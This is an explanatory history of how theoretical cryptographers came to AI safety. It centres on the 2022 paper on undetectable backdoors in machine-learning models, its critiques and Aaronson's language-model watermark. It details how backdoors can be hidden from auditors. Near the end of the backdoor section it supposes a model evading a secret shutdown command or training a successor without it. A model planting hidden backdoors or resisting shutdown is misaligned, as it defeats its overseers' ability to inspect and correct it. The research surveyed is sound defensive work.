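# How theoretical cryptographers came to work on AI safety: the venues and programs that drew them in

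## Theoretical cryptographers, and how to tell what drew them to AI safety

Theoretical cryptography is the branch of computer science that defines what "secure" means and proves that particular schemes meet the definition. AI safety is a separate, younger field whose researchers try to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether because people misuse them or because a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. For a long time, few people worked in both. Since 2022, a small number of theoretical cryptographers, along with some complexity theorists (who study which problems computers can solve efficiently), have published on hidden behaviour in AI models, ways to mark AI-written text, and what an inspector can learn from a model's internals. Some came to this work through a company job, a conference, a research program or a grant, while others had already started before they were invited.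 Telling the two groups apart requires some knowledge of their work and careers.

### Games, adversaries and proofs

A theoretical cryptographer starts by specifying what an adversary may see, how much it can compute, and what counts as a win. In *Lecture 2* of her MIT cryptography course, Yael Kalai (2025) gives the standard account for encryption. Claude Shannon had proved that a cipher that hides messages from every conceivable eavesdropper needs a key at least as long as the message, which is impractical for most uses. Cryptographers got around this by considering only eavesdroppers with limited time. To define security, they let the eavesdropper choose two messages, receive the encryption of one, and guess which it was. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the eavesdropper's *advantage* is how far its success rate exceeds one half. The scheme is secure if no efficient eavesdropper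 has more than a negligible advantage.

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter λ, which one can think of as the key length in bits. "Negligible" means eventually smaller than one over any polynomial in λ, so $2^{-\lambda}$ is negligible but $1/\lambda^2$ is not. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, describe the general pattern of an attack game. The game has two versions that differ only in how the other player behaves, while the adversary follows the same rules in both. Security means that the adversary can hardly tell which version it is playing.

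Take the messages out of this picture and what remains is *computational indistinguishability*. Let $P_n$ and $Q_n$ be two probability distributions, one pair for each value of a size parameter n (λ under another name). They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient randomised algorithm A that receives one sample Z and answers 0 or 1,

$$\left|\Pr_{Z\sim P_n}[A(Z)=1]-\Pr_{Z\sim Q_n}[A(Z)=1]\right|\le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

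The left side is the gap between how often A outputs 1 on samples from P and on samples from Q, and the right side is shorthand for "negligible". *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which the next section discusses, uses this form of the definition.

A small example helps. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that should look random. Wu, in *Cryptographic Definitions*, a set of course notes from the University of Texas at Austin, writes its security as a game in which the adversary receives either a stretched seed or a truly random string. Now consider a lazy generator that copies out its λ-bit seed and adds one last bit, chosen so that the whole string contains an even number of 1s. The adversary counts the 1s and answers 1 if the count is even. On the generator's output it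 always answers 1, on a random string only half the time. The gap is 1/2, and the generator fails. (Every generator fails against an adversary with unlimited time, who can try all $2^{\lambda}$ seeds and see whether any of them yields the string. Hence the restriction to efficient algorithms.)

Security proofs work by *reduction*. Suppose Alice encrypts a long message by stretching a short key with a generator and combining the result with the message bit by bit. To prove that the cipher is good if the generator is, we show that an eavesdropper who breaks the cipher with advantage ε could be used to distinguish the generator's output from a random string. We use the string being tested to encrypt one of two messages picked at random, and the eavesdropper guesses which one it was. If the string is truly random, the encrypted message carries no information and the eavesdropper is right exactly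 half the time. If the string came from the generator, the eavesdropper is right with probability 1/2 + ε. A good generator's output can't be noticeably different from random, so ε must be negligible.

The chain has to end at an unproven assumption. As Yael Kalai points out, an unconditional proof that such encryption exists would also prove that P ≠ NP, settling the best-known open question in the field, so cryptographers prove security assuming that some problem is hard. A common minimal assumption is that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. More specific assumptions concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody knows an efficient way to find short vectors in them.

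Two more tools come up repeatedly. A *pseudorandom function* is a function with a secret key. An adversary without the key can submit inputs of its choice, but it cannot tell whether the values it gets back come from the function or were drawn at random. The key holder can recompute every value of the function.

*Obfuscation* means rewriting a program so that it still works but its code reveals nothing useful about how it works. Indistinguishability obfuscation, the formal version that cryptographers have pursued hardest, guarantees only that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, their obfuscated versions are computationally indistinguishable. Boaz Barak and colleagues introduced it at a conference in 2001. Constructions relied on heuristics or newly conjectured assumptions until *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020)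 gave one based on four better-established assumptions.

### Why some AI safety problems suit them

An *undetectable backdoor* is hidden behaviour in a model, controlled by a secret key, that no efficient test can find without the key. The two distributions being compared are honestly trained models and tampered ones. The attacker holds the key, and the "adversary" of the game is the honest auditor, who may only be able to query the model (the black-box case) or may read all its weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour (the white-box case). A *watermark* is a statistical signal placed in AI output that the holder of a key can detect, so the comparison is between marked and unmarked text. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, built one from a pseudorandom function. In his essay *Theory and AI Alignment*, he also asks what one can learn from a model's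 weights in polynomial time beyond what one could learn by querying it. Obfuscation is a reason to expect that in the worst case some things stay hidden.

Earlier researchers had used "undetectable" colloquially to describe backdoors, in one case because existing defences missed them. Goldwasser and colleagues objected that without definitions and proofs, this leads to "cat-and-mouse games" in which rival groups keep developing new attacks and detectors. The cryptographers hoped to offer a way out of that cycle.

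Ideas from cryptography do not always carry over neatly to machine learning. Cryptography works with bits while deep learning works with real numbers, which *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) gives as a major reason why so little work had linked the two. Goldwasser and colleagues note that indistinguishability obfuscation is not strong enough to give white-box undetectability. They also remark that an earlier construction by other researchers relies on an obfuscated program, which does not look like anything ordinary training produces.

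The analogy also does not apply to backdoors installed only through the labels of poisoned training examples, as Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If training on those examples teaches the model the secret trigger rule, then the training procedure is an efficient way to learn the rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. The defender does need those labelled examples, which may be hard to get, and the argument does not cover the 2022 constructions, which tamper with something other than labels.

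Aaronson admits to a bigger limit, which is that a proof needs a mathematical definition of winning, and nobody has one for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want." He suggests that this might be something like 90% of the problem. Cryptographers have mostly worked on the parts of AI safety that can be stated as a game with a defined way to win. This also matters for the history, because a problem that already looks like cryptography may need very little institutional help to attract cryptographers.

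### Where theorists find problems and earn credit

Theorists earn credit mainly through conferences, where a committee of peers reviews full papers and rejects most of them. The two general ones are STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, and FOCS, the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science. ITCS, Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science, is younger and more open to papers whose main contribution is a new concept or model. COLT, the Conference on Learning Theory, covers the mathematics of machine learning. Cryptographers also have CRYPTO, a large annual meeting for the whole field, and TCC, the Theory of Cryptography Conference, which covers only the field's foundations.

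Cryptography overlaps with learning theory and the rest of theoretical computer science. The 2021 version of the obfuscation result, by Jain, Lin and Sahai, appeared at STOC, and Goldwasser and colleagues took the hard problems behind two of their backdoors from a STOC paper and a COLT paper. Theorists also list authors alphabetically, so readers can't tell from the byline who brought the problem.

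Other routes depend on where a person spends time and who pays for it. Resident programs, such as those of the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing at Berkeley, bring people together around one theme for weeks or months. Professors can take leave from their universities, as Aaronson did to spend two years at OpenAI. Grants pay for students and postdoctoral researchers. After his leave, Aaronson received a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder (formerly Open Philanthropy), to build a group in Austin. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley that does theoretical work on alignment, offers ten-week visiting posts. From here on, "channel" means any such institutional route, including conferences.

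### Degrees of being moved, and the evidence for them

People can go different distances down a channel. From the least commitment to the most:

1. attending a workshop or giving a talk;
2. writing one paper on a safety question;
3. writing again, preferably after the program or the money has ended;
4. taking a lasting post or founding a group.

Checking whether a cryptographer wrote a second AI safety paper is probably the most informative test for the effort it takes. Theorists often work on problems outside their field, so a single paper may only mean that someone found a good problem and had a free summer.

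The order of dates is the most reliable evidence of what caused the move, though it is mainly useful for ruling causes out. According to the announcement of Goldwasser (2024), *Constructing and deConstructing Trust*, the Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser spoke on adversaries in machine learning at Toronto in February 2024. The backdoor paper was two years old by then, but her interest is older still. In the abstract of Goldwasser (2020), *Robustness, Verification, Privacy*, an invited talk at a machine learning conference, she already offered cryptographic models for verifying models and resisting adversarial inputs. In another talk that year, Goldwasser (2020), *The Emerging Role of Cryptography in Trustworthy AI*, she argued that the goals of the two fields now coincide. And in a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford (2025), she recalled giving some version of that lecture five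 or six years before, without most of the results. No program that opened in 2022 or later can have started that interest. Dates are weaker evidence that a program or workshop did prompt a paper, because a paper that appears two months after a workshop may have been under way for a year.

People's own accounts can show what drew them to AI safety when dates can't, though people often remember events as neater than they were. Aaronson says his alignment work started with his leave at OpenAI. Yael Kalai told MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, that cryptographers should "ensure the safety of these AI models", which gives a motive but doesn't explain how she came to hold that view. In a talk on combining several AI models for safety, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Adam Kalai (2025) said that one of his goals is to get cryptographers working on AI safety. He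 wrote the paper with a couple of cryptographers, and his job at OpenAI looks like what brought them in, although one of them is his partner and a family tie would explain that collaboration just as well.

Affiliations and acknowledgements are harder to misremember. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn, Malkin and colleagues, 2024) states that Miranda Christ did the work while a student researcher at Google, and it acknowledges funding from Google, Amazon and the National Science Foundation. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy, but it came from a machine learning group at Stanford, so the grant is no evidence about cryptographers. An affiliation can also suggest too much. *Finding Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning*, a publicity piece about the 2022 backdoor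 paper, introduces Goldwasser as director of the Simons Institute, but that does not show that one of the institute's programs recruited her to the problem.

Later work shows whether the interest lasted, as Goldwasser's clearly did. The abstract of *What Can Cryptography Tell Us About AI?*, an MIT CSAIL seminar talk, lists two 2025 papers on which she is an author, one about the limits of filtering for AI alignment. In spring 2026 she and her co-author Vinod Vaikuntanathan were teaching a course on cryptography and machine learning (MIT, 2026), and the first lecture lists a module on robustness and alignment (Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2026, in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*). These sources don't show what first drew either of them to the subject.

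Talks are the easiest evidence to misread, because a speaker may have done the work before the venue invited them. Aaronson spoke on watermarking at a Simons Institute workshop in 2023, and Gu and colleagues cite the recording. By his own account, he had devised his scheme shortly after arriving at OpenAI, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The talk is therefore evidence that other theorists took up his work, but not that the institute drew him to AI safety.

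The talk might still have influenced someone in the audience, but showing that would take evidence about the listener, and a citation is not enough. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2023) cites Aaronson's plenary talk at CRYPTO 2023 and was first posted that October, about two months after the conference. But it also acknowledges a US Air Force grant whose number points to 2024, so the text was probably revised later, and the citation may have been added then. Better evidence would be a listener with no earlier work on watermarks who published on them afterwards and credited the talk.

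## The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors and where it came from

In April 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir posted *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* online, and presented it at FOCS that year. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa credit the four with starting the line of research on backdoors with a cryptographic proof of undetectability. The 2022 paper is a good first case for this history because the four explain their motive in it at length and two popular articles describe how they came to collaborate.

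### A bank and its loan classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues start from a client who lacks the computing power or expertise to train a model and pays someone else to do it. In their example, a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on the applicant's details and the amount requested. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on examples it has kept back, but it learns almost nothing about rare inputs this way. Snoogle could have built the classifier so that a tiny change to an application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, always gets the loan approved. It could then sell the trick to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether any test would let the bank detect this.

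The adversary in the 2022 paper is a dishonest contractor, and the classifier has no goals of its own. The problem therefore descends from an older one in theoretical computer science, how to check work you have delegated. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier asks random questions of a powerful prover it doesn't trust, and almost certainly catches the prover if it makes a false claim. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed how a client could use such a proof to check an outsourced computation with far less work than redoing it. In 2021 Goldwasser, Rothblum and two other colleagues asked the corresponding question about learning, whether a client can verify that someone else's model is close to the best available with less data than it would need to train one.

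"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" cites both results as possible protection for the bank but explains that they leave a gap. Snoogle could prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. The bank would have to supply or certify the randomness as well, and even that works only if the bank knows which algorithm it wants, which it probably doesn't if it is paying for expertise. So the paper looks like a pessimistic continuation of research that Goldwasser had been doing for more than a decade.

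Cryptographers also had experience of backdoors in their own systems. Young and Yung formalised the idea in 1997. Vaikuntanathan, quoted in BINUS University's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, mentions Dual_EC_DRBG, a widely used random-number generator that turned out to contain a backdoor. The strongest of the 2022 results also work by corrupting a source of randomness.

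Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had already built cryptography into a classifier in 2020, before the 2022 paper. They used digital signatures for the opposite purpose, to make classifiers with weak spots that no efficient attacker can find. Garg and Jha later co-wrote the paper on publicly detectable watermarks mentioned earlier, so they too had started this kind of work before the safety programs arrived.

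### How the four came to work together

According to a single clause in *Finding Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning*, the publicity piece from September 2022, Zamir first met his co-authors while at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He was a visitor there while holding a postdoctoral post at Princeton University. That clause is the clearest statement about how the group met. Ben Brubaker's March 2023 article in Quanta Magazine, *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, focuses on Goldwasser. She had been trying to bring the rigour of cryptography to weaknesses in machine learning, and she teamed up with Vaikuntanathan and the two postdocs to find out whether a backdoor could be completely undetectable.

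One half of the paper relies mainly on digital signatures, and in 1988 Goldwasser and two colleagues had published the first signature scheme with a rigorous proof of security. The other half is based on a problem closely related to ones on which Vaikuntanathan is an expert. Zamir worked on algorithms and on proving what computers can't do. Kim was a postdoc at Berkeley, where Goldwasser also worked, but neither article describes what he contributed.

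Vaikuntanathan told Quanta Magazine that the state of machine learning security reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people were building systems that worked without a theory to explain why. In the same article, Goldwasser hoped for a revival of the exchange between cryptography and machine learning that had been fruitful in the 1980s and 1990s, and Kim agreed. Their remarks suggest that they were drawn to a familiar kind of problem in a new field. None of them mentions alignment or catastrophic risk, though a magazine article may include only a few of their reasons.

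The conference version lists the Simons Institute as one of Goldwasser's affiliations, but that is no better evidence than her directorship that the institute played a part in the paper. Neither popular account mentions a safety organisation, or a Simons program or workshop that led to the paper. Brubaker's article carries an editor's note about the Simons Foundation, which funds the magazine and helps to fund the institute, but the note is a disclosure about the coverage and has no bearing on the research.

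That leaves the Institute for Advanced Study as the only institution named in either article as having brought people together. It hosts visiting scholars from many fields, and Zamir's stay there was an ordinary academic visit. Both articles are short and may have left out other influences, but crediting a safety program with this paper would require some evidence that one was involved.

### What the authors define and prove

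Formally, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains a classifier $\tilde h$, which labels each input +1 or −1, and also outputs a secret key. The other takes any input $x$ together with the key and produces a new input $x'$ such that

$$\|x-x'\|\le\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x).$$

This means the key holder can flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly, where γ limits the size of the change. Machine learning researchers call a slightly changed input that gets misclassified an *adversarial example*. Ordinary classifiers also have many of them.

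Undetectability has the meaning given earlier, with $\tilde h$ compared to what the honest training procedure would have produced, and it again comes in a black-box and a white-box version. (In much of the earlier literature, "black-box" and "white-box" described what the attacker could see. Here they describe the person checking.)

*Non-replicability* is a separate property: someone without the key can watch many inputs being converted into backdoored ones and still be no better at converting a new one. Snoogle would want this for commercial reasons, because otherwise its first customer could work out the method and resell it.

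The broadest theorem is that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. Since that assumption is minimal, these backdoors are possible if any cryptography is. The proof uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody else can forge one. The backdoored classifier departs from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature, which a tester without the key has no realistic chance of producing. Reading the classifier's code wouldn't help the tester find such an input, although it could well reveal the signature check.

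White-box detectors required a different approach, and "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" uses *random Fourier feature* networks, which have a single hidden layer. The weights into that layer are drawn at random and stay fixed, while training adjusts only the final weights. The dishonest trainer runs this algorithm faithfully on the client's data but draws the random weights from a rigged distribution. By the paper's theorem, no efficient algorithm can detect the change, even given the complete network and the training data.

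This rests on a problem called *continuous learning with errors*. The task is to tell ordinary Gaussian noise, which looks the same from every direction, from noise that has a periodic pattern along one secret direction. Brubaker describes the patterned noise as a stack of "Gaussian pancakes" whose stripes are visible only from the side. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang had shown in 2021 that telling the two apart is as hard as certain lattice problems that underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. (The reduction runs on a quantum computer, so the lattice problems must be assumed hard for quantum algorithms as well.) Anyone who could detect the backdoor could therefore solve those lattice problems.

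The paper gave another white-box example for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. It depends on the hardness of *sparse principal component analysis*, the problem of detecting a direction that involves only a few coordinates and along which the data vary more than they should. The conference version called this construction "preliminary", but for Zamir it showed that the random Fourier result was not just luck.

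Undetectable backdoors also limit how well anyone can certify that models are safe from adversarial examples. Suppose that an ideal training procedure produced classifiers without adversarial examples, and that an efficient checker could confirm this. If the procedure had an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer could produce a classifier that looked the same but had an adversarial example next to every input. A checker that was right about both classifiers would distinguish them, which undetectability rules out. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant theoretical roadblock. It applies to any training method, existing or future, that someone can backdoor in this way.

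### How far the results reach

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" summarises its findings by saying that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. That is stronger than what the paper proves, which is that some backdoors are impossible to detect, given certain kinds of model and access. Many others may be easy to find.

The white-box theorems cover two families of small networks, not language models. Their backdoors are hidden in random weights that training doesn't change. Training a modern deep network adjusts all its weights, which might erase any pattern hidden at the start. Aleksander Mądry, a machine learning researcher at MIT, told Brubaker that proofs get far more annoying with many layers, because the effects cascade from one to the next. The signature-based backdoors do survive further training. The paper shows that anyone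 can rewrite any neural network, by adding one layer and modestly increasing its size, so that gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't change it at all. Whether the white-box backdoors could be made equally persistent was an open question.

The white-box backdoors are also replicable, because the same change works on every input. A loan applicant who compared one application before and after Snoogle altered it could make the same change to any friend's application. The authors leave open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. They also show that a client can neutralise even an undetectable backdoor by averaging the model's answers over slightly perturbed inputs, if the client knows how small the backdoor's changes are. A later section covers defences more fully.

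*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses indistinguishability obfuscation to extend white-box hiding to a wider class of networks and to language models. Such obfuscation isn't strong enough by itself. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that the construction gets around this by comparing backdoored models with honest models that also contain obfuscated circuits, so both are equally unreadable. But nobody trains ordinary models that way, and the obfuscation is far too slow for practical use.

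### The objection from Christ and Gunn

In late 2025 Aaronson called the 2022 paper important but added that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa had recently pointed out technical issues with it. He didn't describe the issues, but said the situation needed more work to clarify. Bogdanov and colleagues, including Vafa, have since described one of them in print. They report that in the construction based on continuous learning with errors, someone without the key can efficiently outperform the key holder, and they thank Christ and Gunn for pointing this out.

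Goldwasser and colleagues had compared the backdoored model with an honest one, but hadn't checked how well an outsider could do on the backdoored model. They argued that the backdoor was powerful partly because, for an input with d coordinates, it needs a change of only about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for some small ε, whereas natural adversarial examples need about $\sqrt d$. With 10,000 coordinates and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is roughly 2.5 against 100. The comparison is impressive only if an outsider can't find equally small changes, and for these networks it appears that they can.

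Because the backdoor is undetectable, any outsider's attack that works on backdoored networks must also work on honestly trained ones. Otherwise, running the attack would distinguish the two. So the honest networks were already open to anyone who knew the attack, and Snoogle would gain little by planting a backdoor in them. The argument about certifying robustness is also unconvincing for these networks, because they were never robust.

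The proof that nobody can detect the tampering still holds. So does the signature-based theorem that, without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Aaronson wrote of "issues" in the plural, but it is unclear whether he had anything else in mind. The 2022 authors don't seem to have published a reply, but there is no sign of a quarrel, and Bogdanov and colleagues thank Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan for discussions.

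Bogdanov and colleagues also offer a partial repair. They define a backdoor's *strength* as a ratio comparing the best an efficient outsider can do with the worst the key holder ever does, so any value above 1 is a real advantage for the key holder. They then build backdoors whose strength grows exponentially with how much the network's first layer compresses its input. These work in deep networks if the first layer is a fixed random matrix, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range.

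This backdoor differs from the one in the 2022 paper, where a small change to the input produced a different answer. Here, the key holder can take any input and find a distant one that the network maps to almost the same output. In a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network mapped an altered image of an ankle boot much closer to the original than to another boot.

The new result, which Bogdanov and colleagues published at ICML, a machine learning conference, cannot simply replace the 2022 theorem. Its guarantee is stronger in that it holds against detectors with unlimited computing time, but weaker in that the detector's advantage is small rather than negligible, on the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$ when the first layer compresses n numbers to m. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 would leave an advantage of very roughly 0.1, which a cryptographer would normally consider a failure.

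### Why the attacker's route matters

Kaneko's October 2026 result, introduced earlier, concerns backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. He tested it on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one set-up, the secret rule depended on a single hidden position in the input, and the defender got better at reconstructing the rule as the attacker got better at installing it. In the other, the rule had the same general form, but its key made it an instance of a problem related to lattices, and neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance. He also tested backdoors from the existing literature, triggered by things like sentence structure or writing style, and found the same symmetry between attacker and defender.

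Kaneko exempts the 2022 constructions, which use the randomness of training instead of labels, and he also studies a different problem. His defender already has examples of triggers and wants to recover the rule behind them, while the bank in the 2022 paper's example has never seen a trigger and wants to know whether one exists. A poisoned model could pass the bank's inspection, and a defender could still recover its rule later, once enough backdoored inputs had turned up.

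The result gives a clearer idea of which attacker is dangerous. Snoogle can use cryptography to hide a backdoor because it runs the training and controls the random numbers, while someone who can only slip mislabelled examples into a data set cannot. This fits the original worry about delegation rather well, though it makes the 2022 paper less relevant to the many backdoor attacks that work by poisoning data.

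### Reception, and what the dates rule out

Security people noticed the paper first. Readers of Schneier's post *Undetectable Backdoors in Machine-Learning Models* (2022) were discussing it by 19 April. One thought it seemed to prove that invisible watermarks were possible, but remained doubtful given the history of supposedly unbreakable watermarks. In Brubaker's March 2023 article, researchers outside the team responded warmly, with some reserve. Mądry wasn't surprised by the result and liked having a proof of what the field had suspected. Ankur Moitra, also at MIT, found the paper very thought-provoking and hoped it would lead to results about more complicated models. Yuval Ishai, a cryptographer at the Technion in Israel, was amused that cryptographers had first borrowed problems that are hard for machine learning and were now using them against it.

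No one in this early coverage presented the paper as work on AI alignment. That reading came later, as when Aaronson suggested in 2025 that the good guys could use a hidden backdoor as an off switch, a secret phrase that shuts a model down and that the model can't find by examining its own weights. This gave a possible safety use to a construction that had been about crooked loan approvals, and its authors had not needed to change subject. Aaronson also saw a problem with the idea, since a model might guard against such a command without ever locating it, or train a successor that lacks it.

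The paper came out about seven months before ChatGPT. It also came before Aaronson's arrival at OpenAI and the safety workshops and grants for theorists that later sections describe. The Alignment Research Center already existed, but its researchers published their own work on backdoors only afterwards. These channels therefore can't have drawn the four researchers to the problem.

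## Leaves and stays at AI companies

Scott Aaronson had done no research on AI safety when OpenAI approached him in spring 2022, so his leave there is better evidence than the backdoor paper of whether such positions draw researchers into the field. He had spent most of his career on quantum complexity theory, the study of which problems quantum computers can solve efficiently. Though not primarily a cryptographer, he had come close to cryptography at least once, in a paper on quantum money (banknotes that the laws of physics prevent anyone from copying).

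### A blog exchange and a job offer

Aaronson had followed the people worried about AI risk since the mid-2000s without joining them. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan in early 2023, he said he had never thought superhuman AI impossible. He was put off because the field had neither a mathematical theory nor experiments, so its researchers had no way to learn when they were wrong. He did know Paul Christiano, who had taken his course at MIT and worked with him to turn a course project into the quantum money paper. Christiano later left quantum computing, helped start OpenAI's safety group and then founded the Alignment Research Center.

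In *OpenAI!*, the June 2022 blog post announcing his leave, Aaronson wrote that the job grew out of an exchange in his blog's comments. Some readers had asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He replied that money wasn't the main thing, and that he would need an answerable technical question, even a small one, on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike, who led the safety group at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious, then introduced him to Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist.

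Aaronson doubted that he was the right person, since he had studied AI only briefly as a graduate student around 2000. He also couldn't move to San Francisco, because he had two young children, a wife with a professorship in Austin, and a group of students and postdocs. OpenAI offered to let him work from Texas and visit every month or two, and to pay his salary so that he wouldn't have to teach. He kept 30% of his time for his quantum group. The leave was to last one year.

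The recruiters removed the practical obstacles, but he also had his own reasons to accept. GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's text and image generators, had impressed him, and he thought researchers could now test ideas about safety on real systems. He admitted that he had waited until the subject was respectable.

### From interactive proofs to a watermark

OpenAI's safety researchers hoped a complexity theorist could use interactive proofs to show how a person, as the weak verifier, might get the truth out of a much more capable AI, for instance by having two AIs debate. Aaronson found them more enthusiastic about complexity theory's relevance than he was. He told Filan that he never got the idea to work as more than an analogy, because interactive proofs require the disputed claim to be a mathematical statement.

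In the June announcement he listed three other directions he might take, none of which was watermarking. He might develop a theory of learning in settings where a wrong move can be fatal, or study either the computational difficulty of explaining why a network gave a particular output or how weaker agents could check stronger ones. The last was close to what OpenAI wanted.

The idea came to him over the summer, when he started asking how people would misuse GPT. A group of trolls had partly prompted the question by impersonating people on his blog, which a language model would make much easier. Students would use GPT to write essays, and propagandists and spammers would use it too. All of them would need to hide that a machine had written the text.

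He considered two other ways of catching them. OpenAI could log everything its models wrote and let people check a text against the log, but clever queries might reveal what other users had been doing. Or it could train a classifier to recognise AI writing. Existing classifiers made embarrassing mistakes, such as attributing parts of the Bible to a machine, and they would have to keep improving as language models got better at writing like people. A watermark doesn't depend on AI text reading differently from human text, because the company adds the signal itself.

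### How the scheme picks a word

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns every candidate token $i$ a probability $p_i$, and the software normally draws one at random with those probabilities. Aaronson keeps the probabilities but replaces the random draw.

A pseudorandom function with a secret key takes each candidate together with the few tokens before it and returns a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. (He used strings of five tokens, so the candidate and the previous four.) The software then picks the token for which

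$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

is largest. The exponent handicaps unlikely tokens. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1, and the function returns 0.5 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no". Then "yes" gets $0.5^{1/0.9}\approx 0.46$ and "no" gets $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$, so "yes" wins despite its lower r. To beat it, "no" would have needed an r above about 0.93.

It turns out that this handicap is exactly the right size. To someone without the key the r's look like independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, so we can treat them that way. Say token i has received the value r. Another token j loses to it if $r_j^{1/p_j}<r^{1/p_i}$, which is the same as $r_j<r^{p_j/p_i}$, and a uniform random number satisfies this with probability $r^{p_j/p_i}$. Token i has to beat all the others, so we multiply these probabilities together. The exponents add up to $(1-p_i)/p_i$, since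 the other tokens' probabilities sum to $1-p_i$. Averaging over r gives

$$\Pr[\text{token } i \text{ wins}]=\int_0^1 r^{(1-p_i)/p_i}\,dr=\frac{1}{\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}+1}=p_i.$$

Each token therefore appears with exactly the probability the model assigned it. Aaronson said this surprised people at first, since they expected a watermark to make the writing at least slightly worse. Simpler schemes do risk that, because they use a keyed function to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and then raise the probability of the green ones, which changes the model's output.

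The scheme also gives cryptographers a familiar guarantee, because anyone who could tell the marked choices from truly random ones would have broken the pseudorandom function. But the same few tokens always produce the same r's, so a user who repeats a question may get the same answer every time, whereas ordinary sampling would vary. Aaronson suggested mixing in some true randomness, though this would weaken the signal. Under the strict definition of computational indistinguishability, an adversary allowed to ask many questions could still use the repetitions to detect the watermark.

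### Detecting it

Whoever checks a suspicious essay doesn't have the prompt, so they can't recompute the model's probabilities. With the text and the key, though, they can recompute the value $r_t$ for the token at each position t, and add up

$$S=\sum_t \ln\frac{1}{1-r_t}.$$

A value of 0.5 contributes about 0.7 to this score, and a value of 0.99 contributes 4.6. Watermarked text has too many values close to 1, because the scheme favoured them. (Not needing the probabilities is evidently easy to forget. In a university course whose students had to build this watermark for DNA sequences, UC San Diego's *Lecture16 watermarking part3* reports that about half the groups got it right, and that a common error was to use the model's likelihoods in the detector.)

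The simplest case is a text in which the model always has two equally likely next tokens. In unmarked text, each r is a uniform random number, so $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$ follows the exponential distribution with mean and standard deviation 1. In marked text, both tokens have the same exponent, so the model picks the one with the larger r, and its contribution is the larger of two independent exponential values.

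The mean of that larger value is 1.5. One way to see this is to imagine two light bulbs that don't age and each last a year on average. With both burning, the first fails after half a year on average. The other is still as good as new, so it lasts another year on average.

Unmarked texts of 100 tokens score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Marked texts of that length average 150, which is five standard deviations higher. If we flag every text that scores above 130, we wrongly flag about 3 in 1,000 unmarked texts and miss about 3 in 100 marked ones.

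Real text is harder to watermark because models often give one token nearly all the probability. After "The ball rolls down the", GPT gave "hill" a probability of more than 99%. When only one token is possible, the scheme must choose it whatever its r, so the score provides no evidence of a watermark. If one token has a probability of 99% and a single alternative has 1%, the mean score per token is about 1.05, and it would take more than 10,000 such tokens to get the gap that 100 coin flips gave. A list of the first 200 prime numbers leaves almost no room for a watermark, except perhaps in its spacing.

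The general measure of this freedom of choice is *entropy*. Aaronson proved that if the average entropy per token is δ and we accept a probability α of being wrong, the number of tokens needed grows like

$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the length required, while being ten times more confident adds only a fixed amount. No rule for choosing tokens can overcome zero entropy without changing what the model writes.

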